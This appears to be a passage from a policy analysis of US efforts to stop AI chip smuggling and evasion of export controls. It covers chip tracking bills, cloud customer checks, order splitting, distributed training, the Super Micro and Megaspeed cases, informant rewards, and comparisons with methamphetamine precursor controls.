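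These deadlines are long for a market growing this fast. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the first requirement. If Congress passed the committee's version in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. At the growth rate assumed earlier, companies would sell about 80 million H100-equivalents in that year, compared with 53 million in all the years before. Many of those chips would stay in the United States, but the requirement would apparently not cover chips exported before it took effect, unless someone moved them again.

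The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing in 2026 is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Support for including it grew in November because of the scandal over the former head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. On 1 December lawmakers were still circulating revised wording, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

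### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, so Nvidia's own software is better evidence that basic location checks are feasible. However, those checks still seem untested against someone trying to cheat.

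A second objection concerns security. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could be used as a backdoor into its chips, and Nvidia has argued against building in any backdoor or kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. A timed reply needs neither, and Transformer notes that it doesn't expose the data a chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch and doesn't ban one.

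Foreign customers also have some reason to fear that tracking is a first step towards remote control. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose licences for operating advanced processors in 2027. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it connects.

Tracking could reduce sales, which matter far more than the price of the servers. Transformer describes the worry that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, although Huawei's products were well behind in quality and scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking would instead increase exports, because BIS could approve more sales and concentrate on the chips that go missing. Without tracking, it argues, BIS has to either restrict sales broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling.

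This argument is reasonable for a country where smuggling is the government's main concern, but it depends on the government relaxing its controls afterwards. The 2025 draft expressed the hope that verification would lead to larger shipments, but called on Commerce only to make recommendations and possibly issue licences faster. Since November 2026 the United States has also restricted sales to several countries partly because of who rents the chips there, and proof that a chip is still in Malaysia doesn't show who is renting it.

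### Knowing the cloud customer

The owner of the machines is usually best placed to notice a worrying customer. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two AI policy researchers, proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks do for account holders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises how the monitoring would work. A provider would count the chip-hours each customer uses, and warnings would go off when the total reached set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code.

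Counting hours would catch a company that rents 700 H100s for two years, which the November 2026 rule misses because it ignores time. If regulators set the threshold at 7 million chip-hours, about what a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes, with a warning at half, the count would go:

Warning: 3,500,000 ÷ 700 = 5,000 hours, or about 208 days

Threshold: 7,000,000 ÷ 700 = 10,000 hours, or about 417 days

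The provider would have seven months' notice between the two. Most of the data already exists, because providers record chip types and hours for billing. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but those users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

In January 2024, the US government proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report deals that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover an independent Singaporean cloud company with its own Nvidia chips. BIS had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked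 the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The diligence duties of November 2026 reach further abroad because they require chip suppliers to ask about a foreign data centre's tenants.

A cloud check therefore catches the customer who rents instead of buying, which neither a purchase record nor a location check can do. It could even catch someone renting second-hand chips, if the owner reports the rental. Officials also have more options with a rented chip than with a smuggled one. Schneider, Patel and Nanos, in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, discuss the case for renting to Chinese companies, which is that American suppliers earn money and the service can later be cut off.

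The checks miss any company that runs its own smuggled chips, because it has no cloud provider. They also miss customers of foreign clouds that use only Huawei's hardware. A customer that one provider turns away can divide its work among several others. If it spreads 7 million chip-hours evenly over five providers, each sees 1.4 million, well below the 3.5 million that triggers a warning, so somebody would have to add up the five accounts to detect the total.

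Ownership is also easy to miss. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose and one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", is a subsidiary of a Chinese-owned group. CBS also found that some such companies had sold or leased advanced chips to others in Southeast Asia. A provider that checks only a customer's address would see a Californian business, so it has to trace the ownership up to the parent company.

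### Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants

Nvidia reportedly resisted such checks. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor, describes negotiations in January 2026 over the terms for selling H200s to China. Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly called a requirement to know cloud customers a deal-killer. The terms would also have required chip sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

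By the summer, however, Nvidia itself was reportedly limiting how much its cloud partners could sell to Chinese clients. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, five people told the Financial Times that the company requires these partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and applies it worldwide, but only to future contracts. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it.

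Under the cap, a large provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, about 65 times the amount that now requires a US licence under the November rule. The cap is stricter than that rule only for data centres with fewer than about 1,550 H100s, where 49% is less than the rule's limit of roughly 758 chips.

A cap on the share of chips each provider rents to Chinese companies can also move those tenants between providers without much reducing the number of chips they rent. Suppose one provider rents all of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies and another rents none of its 10,000 to them. If about half the tenants switch places, each provider can have 4,900 chips with Chinese customers, and the total falls by only 2%, from 10,000 to 9,800. Real providers can't exchange customers so neatly, and a Singapore-based company complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese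 clients outside the United States. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, where providers may have more room under the cap.

Nvidia can enforce its limit by refusing to sell a provider more chips, which is a strong threat while supply is short. It has also begun to require Fleet Intelligence from Southeast Asian companies that want to become cloud partners, so it can check a provider's account of its chips against data from the chips themselves. Its record with customers is less reassuring. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees are on its trade-compliance team. Nvidia says it had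 blocked sales to Megaspeed by the summer of 2025, yet shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing its chips reached Megaspeed over the following eight months.

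## Whether buyers can split or disguise large purchases

A rule about large purchases works only if someone can tell which purchases are large. A buyer can split a large order into small ones, or place it openly and lie about where the chips are going. American banks have dealt with customers who split large transactions for about fifty years.

### Deposits just under $10,000

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury's rules, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, but the customer can still make them. Drug traffickers soon avoided these reports by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, such as ten of $9,900, and sending couriers to make them at different branches. For years courts disagreed about whether this was illegal, since each deposit complied with the rule. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid a report, even if the money was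 earned legally.

Aggregation rules deal with the simplest kinds of splitting. A bank has to add up the cash transactions across all its branches that it knows are by or for the same person, and report them if they total more than $10,000 in one business day. This catches a courier who splits a large deposit among three branches in an afternoon, but not one who splits it among three banks or spreads it over a week.

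Since 1996, banks have also had to file suspicious-activity reports on transactions of $5,000 or more if they suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash rule. These reports depend on the bank's judgement, so customers can't work out how many $9,000 deposits they can make without being reported. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, suggests that AI regulators could similarly audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed chip purchases.

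Nobody knows how much structuring banks miss, but false alarms are better documented. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 every few days because the shop's insurance covers only $10,000 of cash. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of the tax authorities' structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine cases out of ten. The authorities had already stopped pursuing most such cases by then, and in 2019 Congress passed a law restricting seizures of the money. Banks and other businesses also bear the cost of filing reports that mostly go unread. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of the cash reports filed over ten years.

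### A buyer who wants 6,000 H100s

Suppose a company needs permission to acquire more than 750 H100s, which is close to the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. An AI developer wants 6,000, for about $150 million, and expects to be refused. The steps it would have to take to avoid needing permission depend on which purchases the rule adds together.

| What the rule counts as one purchase | How the buyer stays within 750 | What this costs the buyer |
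|---|---|---|
| Each order | Places eight orders of 750 | Some extra paperwork |
| All orders by one named company | Sets up eight subsidiaries | Registration fees |
| All orders under one ultimate owner | Finds eight apparently independent owners | Eight outsiders who each control $19 million of its chips |
| All orders under one owner, and all chips at linked sites | Finds eight owners and eight sites with no visible connection | The outsiders, eight buildings and slower training |

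If no one adds up a buyer's orders, splitting a large purchase costs almost nothing. Adding them up by company name barely helps, because registering new companies costs a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of a $150 million purchase. Adding them up by ultimate owner makes evasion much harder, because the developer then has to buy through outsiders instead of subsidiaries it controls, and an outsider could keep the chips, demand more money or talk to the authorities.

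If officials count chips by site, they can notice 6,000 chips in one building even if they never discover that the eight owners are connected. The November rule counts by ultimate parent and by linked site, as MeriTalk reports, but only for the compute that restricted companies use. It doesn't total what one buyer has acquired worldwide.

Someone also has to add up a buyer's orders across sellers. If the developer's eight orders go to eight distributors, each distributor sells 750 chips and has nothing to report. Banks have the same problem, because no bank sees a customer's deposits at other banks. Officials could total the orders, but only if sellers report small orders to them. So the threshold for recording a sale has to be much lower than the threshold for requiring permission. If sellers recorded every sale above 50 chips, the developer would need 120 orders to keep all its purchases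 unrecorded. If they recorded every sale, splitting would be useless unless the buyer also hid who owned the chips.

False alarms would follow here too. Suppose companies place 5,000 orders a year for between 500 and 750 chips, and 20 of these are parts of a larger order. A good screening method flags 18 of the 20, but also 5% of the honest orders:

4,980 × 0.05 = 249 false alarms

18 ÷ (18 + 249) ≈ 7%

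Only about one alarm in fifteen would be real. Some of the others would come from conglomerates whose bank and hospital businesses had each ordered 600 chips without knowing about the other's order. Such a company would lose an hour explaining itself under a reporting rule, but it may lose its place in the queue for chips under a licensing rule. Officials can therefore flag purchases on much weaker evidence if companies only have to provide information.

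### Whether scattered chips are useful

The developer in the example ends up with eight clusters of 750. For serving customers or running small experiments, these are nearly as good as one cluster of 6,000, because the jobs don't depend on each other. A large training run is harder to divide, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 49 days on one cluster of 6,000 H100s and about 389 days on one cluster of 750.

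Rahman, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated how far a developer could get by spreading a training run over many small sites. In this method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then combines its changes with those of the other sites. The sites therefore communicate much less often, but their copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work.

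Some of the simulated conditions are difficult for the developer. Each site is limited to the computing power of 16 H100s, which is the limit in a proposed international agreement and the strictest that Rahman found. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and a regulator is looking for them. But the developer is allowed about two years.

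| Size of run (operations) | Where a rule uses that size | Sites | Cost of hardware | Run in one cluster that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the proposed agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Splitting a training run across sites wastes little compute for the smallest run but a great deal for the largest. With 34 sites, the chips do only about 37% as much useful work as they would in one place. Each site also has too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer trains a smaller model for longer. At 10²⁶ operations, the resulting model is only as good as one trained with about a fifth as many operations in an ordinary cluster. Rahman estimates that distributing a 10²⁵-operation run costs roughly three times as much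 in total as doing it centrally.

The study concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with clusters smaller than any proposed monitoring threshold, which is a serious problem for rules based only on cluster size. But the run in the middle row needs just 544 chips (34 sites of 16), which would fit in one building under a 750-chip threshold. A developer with two years to spare wouldn't have to split the chips across sites to do that run under the present US threshold.

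Few developers can spend two years on a run, though. Rahman derives that limit by assuming that a treaty has slowed progress in hardware and software. By the same method, a run in today's market should last no more than about four and a half months, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and software will overtake a longer one. According to the study, even six months would be enough to break the thresholds, but doing the same work in six months instead of two years takes at least four times as many chips, and efficiency falls as sites are added.

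Larger sites help the developer. Rahman didn't simulate eight sites of 750 H100s, but seven of the small sites retain about 60% of their efficiency. If the eight larger sites also retained 60%, the developer would finish a 10²⁵-operation run in about 81 days, compared with 49 days with all 6,000 chips at one site and 389 days with only one 750-chip site. A 750-chip threshold would therefore delay this developer by about a month, unless officials also recognized that the sites were linked.

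The figures are less reliable for larger runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models, and the simulations extend them to up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so the result for 10²⁴ is a modest extrapolation, while the one for 10²⁶ is closer to an educated guess. The study also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which might not be true for the largest runs.

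Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, since each site can use less than 40 megabits per second and look like a busy household. Rahman prefers a chip registry with location checks, because a scattered operation needs more chips in total and so has more of them to hide. The study also proposes counting a site's memory as well as its speed. Some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, have a lot of memory for their speed, so a developer can fit a larger model on a site that stays below a limit on speed alone. Requiring sites to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would force the developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of the 10²⁵-operation run by about half.

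Rahman considers scattering chips unattractive for now because of the extra cost. Buying one large batch and disguising its destination is probably cheaper, and the two best-known American cases look more like that than like splitting purchases.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March, and a court unsealed it two days later (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

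Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a front company in Southeast Asia order the servers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that this one company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the front company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Fox News reports that the defendants allegedly diverted $510 million worth within a few weeks in 2025.

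Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

Finding this buyer did not require adding up small orders. If a server costs $30,000 to $40,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would pay for roughly 60,000 to 80,000 H100s, about a hundred times the quantity in the November rule. Every proposed purchase threshold would have covered the front company, except perhaps the 200,000-chip threshold for talks between governments.

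A registry of purchases would have helped less than that suggests, because it would have listed the front company as the owner, and the seller's and buyer's reports would have matched. Know-your-customer checks by the seller are also of little use if the seller's own people chose the customer. Officials had to check whether the servers were still there, and they tried. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun helped set up "dummy" servers for an inspection in December 2025. The real servers were already in China, and Sun also made false statements to the Commerce Department officer who came to inspect.

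Better records would have helped here if they had included each chip's identifying number. An inspector with that list could have opened a few servers or had the chips authenticate with their secret keys, and a dummy would have failed either test. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors think nearly all of the money had been spent by the time of the December 2025 inspection. A location check in the first months would have found that hardly any of the company's thousands of new chips responded. That might have stopped most of the shipments, although the front company could have claimed for a while that its data centre wasn't ready.

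### Megaspeed and the seventeen months

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, bought on an even larger scale, and in its own name. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia and imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as relayed by Thairath Online, puts the number of chips at around 136,000.

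Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. By early December 2026 the authorities had announced no charges against it. Renting chips outside China to Chinese companies was legal in those years, so Megaspeed's purchases alone are not evidence of smuggling.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Megaspeed's internal records, which contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but that includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. A Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether Megaspeed obtained any US licences it needed.

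The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Late that year, according to Tom's Hardware, its inspectors visited a Malaysian site and reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates when they should have been running. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) adds that in June investigators visited the company in Singapore with local police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

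Seventeen months later, in November 2026, Commerce finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department also listed a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips.

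Nvidia's list was a weak substitute in the meantime. Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips, dated July 2025, the month after the no-sell decision. At $3.2 million each, these were probably racks of 72 chips, or about 18,000 chips in total. The order casts doubt on a Tom's Hardware report that Megaspeed had stopped all purchases of Nvidia hardware by mid-2025, but Reuters couldn't confirm that the order was delivered. The New York Times investigation of Nvidia's compliance provides stronger evidence, citing shipping records of equipment that reached Megaspeed after Nvidia's block.

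The buyer on that order was Speedmatrix, and the seller was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. A ban raises the same aggregation problem as a threshold. If Nvidia's decision applied only to direct sales to Megaspeed itself, a subsidiary could still buy from a reseller. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the decision covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the government's account of the investigation didn't address this.

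A registry would have spared investigators their May 2025 request to Nvidia and could have linked the subsidiaries' orders. It would have been less useful for finding the ultimate owner. C4ADS describes a web of owners who may have ties to China, and a registry that relied on Megaspeed's declaration would have recorded whatever owners the company named.

Quicker action would probably have made more difference. If Commerce had added Speedmatrix to the Entity List in June 2025, before the July order, the restriction would have bound Aivres and every other supplier, not only Nvidia. Commerce's agents had just interviewed the company's chief executive, so it had less reason to worry that a listing would alert the company to the investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had been pushing for a listing and that the decision was up to Commerce. None of this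 shows that the chips went to China, and an early listing could have put an innocent company out of business. Still, the government had enough doubts to send investigators abroad, and it could have required licences for new deliveries while they investigated.

### Paying people to report smuggling

Splitting and disguising large purchases both require accomplices. The Super Micro scheme allegedly used people to place the orders, repack the servers and arrange the dummy ones. Rahman argues that scattering training across hundreds of sites also requires employing many more people than a single data centre would, and any of them could report it.

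The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of any fine the government collects as a result of their original information. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. BIS would have to set up a secure way to report, keep informants' identities confidential, and open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

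The Legal 500 mentions a $36 million BIS penalty against the German company Bosch. A fine of that size would earn an informant between $3.6 million and $10.8 million, which would give a warehouse worker a good reason to report unmarked boxes. But the reward is a share of the money collected, so someone who exposes a shell company with an empty bank account may get nothing. Rewards work best against businesses with assets that American courts can reach, such as server makers and established distributors.

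A reward of this size will attract mistaken and malicious reports along with good ones, and BIS would have to sort through them with its existing staff because the bill provides no new money beyond the fines. The House also has to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and this bill is not one of them.

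Rewards would help most in cases like Super Micro's, where insiders knew what inspectors didn't. They would have added less in Megaspeed's case, because the 60-day deadline is for opening an investigation and Commerce had already opened that one in 2024.

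## What happened when drug ingredients and prescription opioids were controlled

Researchers know more about what happened when governments controlled drugs and their ingredients than about structuring, where banks can only guess how much they miss. Officials have tried purchase logs, quantity limits and permission requirements on the same goods, sometimes in neighbouring states a few years apart, and hospitals and police recorded some of the results.

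Most of this evidence concerns methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. It differs by one oxygen atom from pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, so US policy has concentrated on who can buy pseudoephedrine and a close relative, ephedrine.

### The closure of two suppliers in 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for methamphetamine made in the United States. A new law had made this easier by ending a record-keeping exemption for some ephedrine distributors and allowing the DEA to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

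Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market before and after the closures, using data from California.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions for amphetamines | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
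| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price recovered more than a year before the other measures, so anyone judging the shortage by price alone would have thought it was over by the autumn. Researchers who use black-market prices to study chip smuggling could make the same mistake.

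Even a temporary shortage prevents some harm. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the total reduction would equal 4.5 months of normal admissions (0.5 × 18 ÷ 2).

The study's main weakness is that the whole country lost the same suppliers at the same time, leaving no unaffected region to compare with California. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg acknowledge in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013) that the evidence comes largely from changes over time, which makes it hard to tell how long a control's effects last if the market or the law is also changing. They also doubt that such an abrupt loss of supply can predict the effects of ordinary enforcement.

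### Limits on cold medicine

The first federal law, in 1988, covered bulk powder but not tablets. Later laws restricted tablets but exempted blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, drug producers responded to each law by switching to whatever it left out, and many American laboratories ended up using ordinary cold medicine from shops.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those medicines as well. They limited how much a customer could buy, and most required identification. Shops had to keep the products out of customers' reach, and in 24 states they had to log buyers. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare, month by month, states that already had limits with states that did not.

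The laws cut the number of laboratories police discovered by 36%, or about five a month in the average state. Small laboratories accounted for much of the decline, so production capacity fell by less, about 26%. But the price of methamphetamine didn't rise, and its purity may have increased slightly. Workplace and hospital drug tests showed no change in use, and drug arrests didn't change either.

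Dobkin and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine from elsewhere replaced the lost production. The timing fits, since seizures at the south-west border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35% between 2004 and 2006.

The case for complete replacement is weaker than it looks, though. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories able to make less than ten pounds supplied only 35% of US consumption in 2004. If these lost 26% of their output and nobody replaced it, consumption would have fallen by:

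0.35 × 0.26 ≈ 9%

The estimated change in positive workplace tests is close to zero, with a margin of error of just under 10%, so a fall of 9% could have gone undetected. Urine tests are also poor at detecting people who cut down without stopping. Halving the dose shortens the three to five days in which a user tests positive by only 9 to 12 hours. Dobkin and colleagues acknowledge that the laws may have affected too small a part of the supply.

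The laboratory figures include only laboratories that police found. If shop logs helped police find more of them, the true decline was larger than 36%. Several national chains also introduced limits everywhere in 2005, before some states required them, which would make the laws look less effective. The results were similar when the analysis included only the 22 states that had acted before then.

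*Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este, 2015) used county data and found almost the same fall in laboratories, 37%. It also found that property and violent crime fell by 8% to 16%, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any such fall after the much larger shock of 1995. The draft is marked preliminary and incomplete, so its crime figures should be treated with caution.

### Purchase logs and the people who got around them

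A 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month, and required shops to keep a log. A buyer could still exceed the limits by visiting several shops, because clerks couldn't see other shops' paper logs. By the end of 2012, 19 states had therefore connected their shops to an electronic system that checks each purchase in real time and alerts the clerk if the buyer has reached the limit.

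*Drug Control* (2013), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, compares these systems with laws that require a prescription. In 2011 the main electronic system, which covered 11 states, recorded 15.5 million purchases and blocked another 435,000, about 2.7% of all attempts.

Electronic tracking did not reduce the number of laboratories. Nationwide, police reported over 24,000 laboratory incidents (which include dump sites and seized equipment) in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007, and over 15,000 in 2010. Incidents rose faster in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. Between 2007 and 2011, they rose almost fourfold in Tennessee, nearly sixfold in Kentucky and nearly ninefold in Oklahoma. Tracking is unlikely to have caused this, since laboratories were spreading through the South and Midwest anyway. GAO did not estimate how many laboratories these states would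 have had without tracking.

Officials attribute much of the increase to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people to each buy the legal maximum and then pools the purchases. This resembles splitting cash deposits, but each buyer is a real, separate customer, so adding up one person's purchases doesn't expose the scheme. Organisers recruited students, elderly people and homeless people, among others. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

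Some of them also used false identities. In 2012 police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The system had blocked one purchase. Under the federal limit of 9 grams a month, eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in the same period. The false identities let them buy only slightly more, but presumably kept the same eight names from appearing in the log every month.

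A new method of making methamphetamine also appeared around 2007. It needed less pseudoephedrine per batch, so a limit of 9 grams a month became less of an obstacle. Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips in the same way, because developers need fewer chips to get the same result.

Police in Indiana and Tennessee objected that the electronic system gave them fewer leads. Their earlier systems had recorded illegal purchases without stopping them, so officers could identify the buyer and get a warrant. After the new system began to refuse these sales, buyers no longer broke the limit. A chip regulator would face the same choice between blocking large orders and recording them. If sellers automatically refuse every order above 750 chips, a buyer learns to order 740, but a regulator who quietly records the large orders can investigate them.

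### Requiring a prescription

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. This is the closest equivalent to licensing, because someone other than the seller has to approve the purchase. Neither state set a maximum amount, and a patient could often get a prescription by telephone.

Mississippi provides better evidence than Oregon. Oregon's prescription rule began only months after the federal rule, when the state's laboratory incidents had already fallen by 63% from their 2004 peak. GAO's statistical model associates the prescription rule with a further fall of over 90%, but two earlier studies did not find a significant effect. Incidents also fell by 76% to 94% between 2005 and 2011 in the states around Oregon, none of which required a prescription.

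Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, estimated the law's effect using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen to resemble Mississippi before the law. The average consisted almost entirely of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. In the two years after the law took effect, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 expected without the law. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other places as if it had passed such a law, and none showed an effect as strong as Mississippi's.

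The price of methamphetamine didn't change noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the law closed small laboratories but probably made little difference to how easily people could get the drug. The price data are noisy because they come from the samples police happened to send to the DEA's laboratories. The estimated drop in the number of laboratories may also be too large, because any producers who moved from Mississippi to neighboring Tennessee would have lowered the count in Mississippi and raised it in the synthetic control.

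GAO lists few drawbacks. Doctors and pharmacists reported no large increase in work, and patients made few complaints, though nobody had surveyed them since the laws took effect. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no laboratory supplied through forged or improper prescriptions, apparently because driving to another state was much easier.

### Purchases across the state line

Data from Mississippi and neighbouring states allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate. Mississippi's recorded sales of pseudoephedrine products fell from 748,743 units in 2009 to 191,008 in 2011, including prescriptions. The electronic systems in neighbouring states recorded about 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi identification.

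Purchases that disappeared: 748,743 − 191,008 = 557,735

Share that may have moved: 172,000 ÷ 557,735 ≈ 31%

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 172,000 buyers had colds, and some had always shopped across the border. They also made these purchases over more than a year, while the fall in sales is for a single year. On the other hand, Tennessee joined the system only in January 2012, and the records miss anyone with false papers from another state. Still, it seems unlikely that all the purchases moved.

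Most of the missing purchases were probably not made elsewhere. Sales of phenylephrine, the legal substitute, fell slightly between 2009 and 2011, so people with colds don't seem to have switched to it in large numbers. Some may have gone without a decongestant. Other buyers may have been supplying drug laboratories that then closed.

Purchases across the border still mattered because they supplied many of the remaining laboratories. In Oregon, police traced the pseudoephedrine to neighbouring states in every case where they could find the source. Arkansas responded in 2011 by requiring a prescription from anyone without identification issued by the state or the military, and Alabama passed a law in 2012 that requires one from residents of states with a prescription rule. Both states border Mississippi, and in effect they began to help enforce its prescription rule. A country that licenses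 chips would want the same help from its neighbours.

### Production in Mexico

Production also moved between countries in both directions. Mexico tightened its rules on wholesale trade in pseudoephedrine in 2005 and on distribution in 2006. In 2007 it began requiring prescriptions and closed a pharmaceutical company that had been diverting pseudoephedrine, and in 2008 it banned the drug. Cunningham and colleagues link the rebound of American laboratories after 2007 partly to these measures. When pseudoephedrine became scarce in Mexico, buying it a few boxes at a time in American pharmacies became more attractive.

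The Mexican controls seem to have reduced supply for a while. *Mexico's methamphetamine precursor chemical interventions* (James Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) found that treatment admissions fell in both Mexico and Texas after the first restrictions and the closure of the company. Like the 1995 study, it relies on timing, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed.

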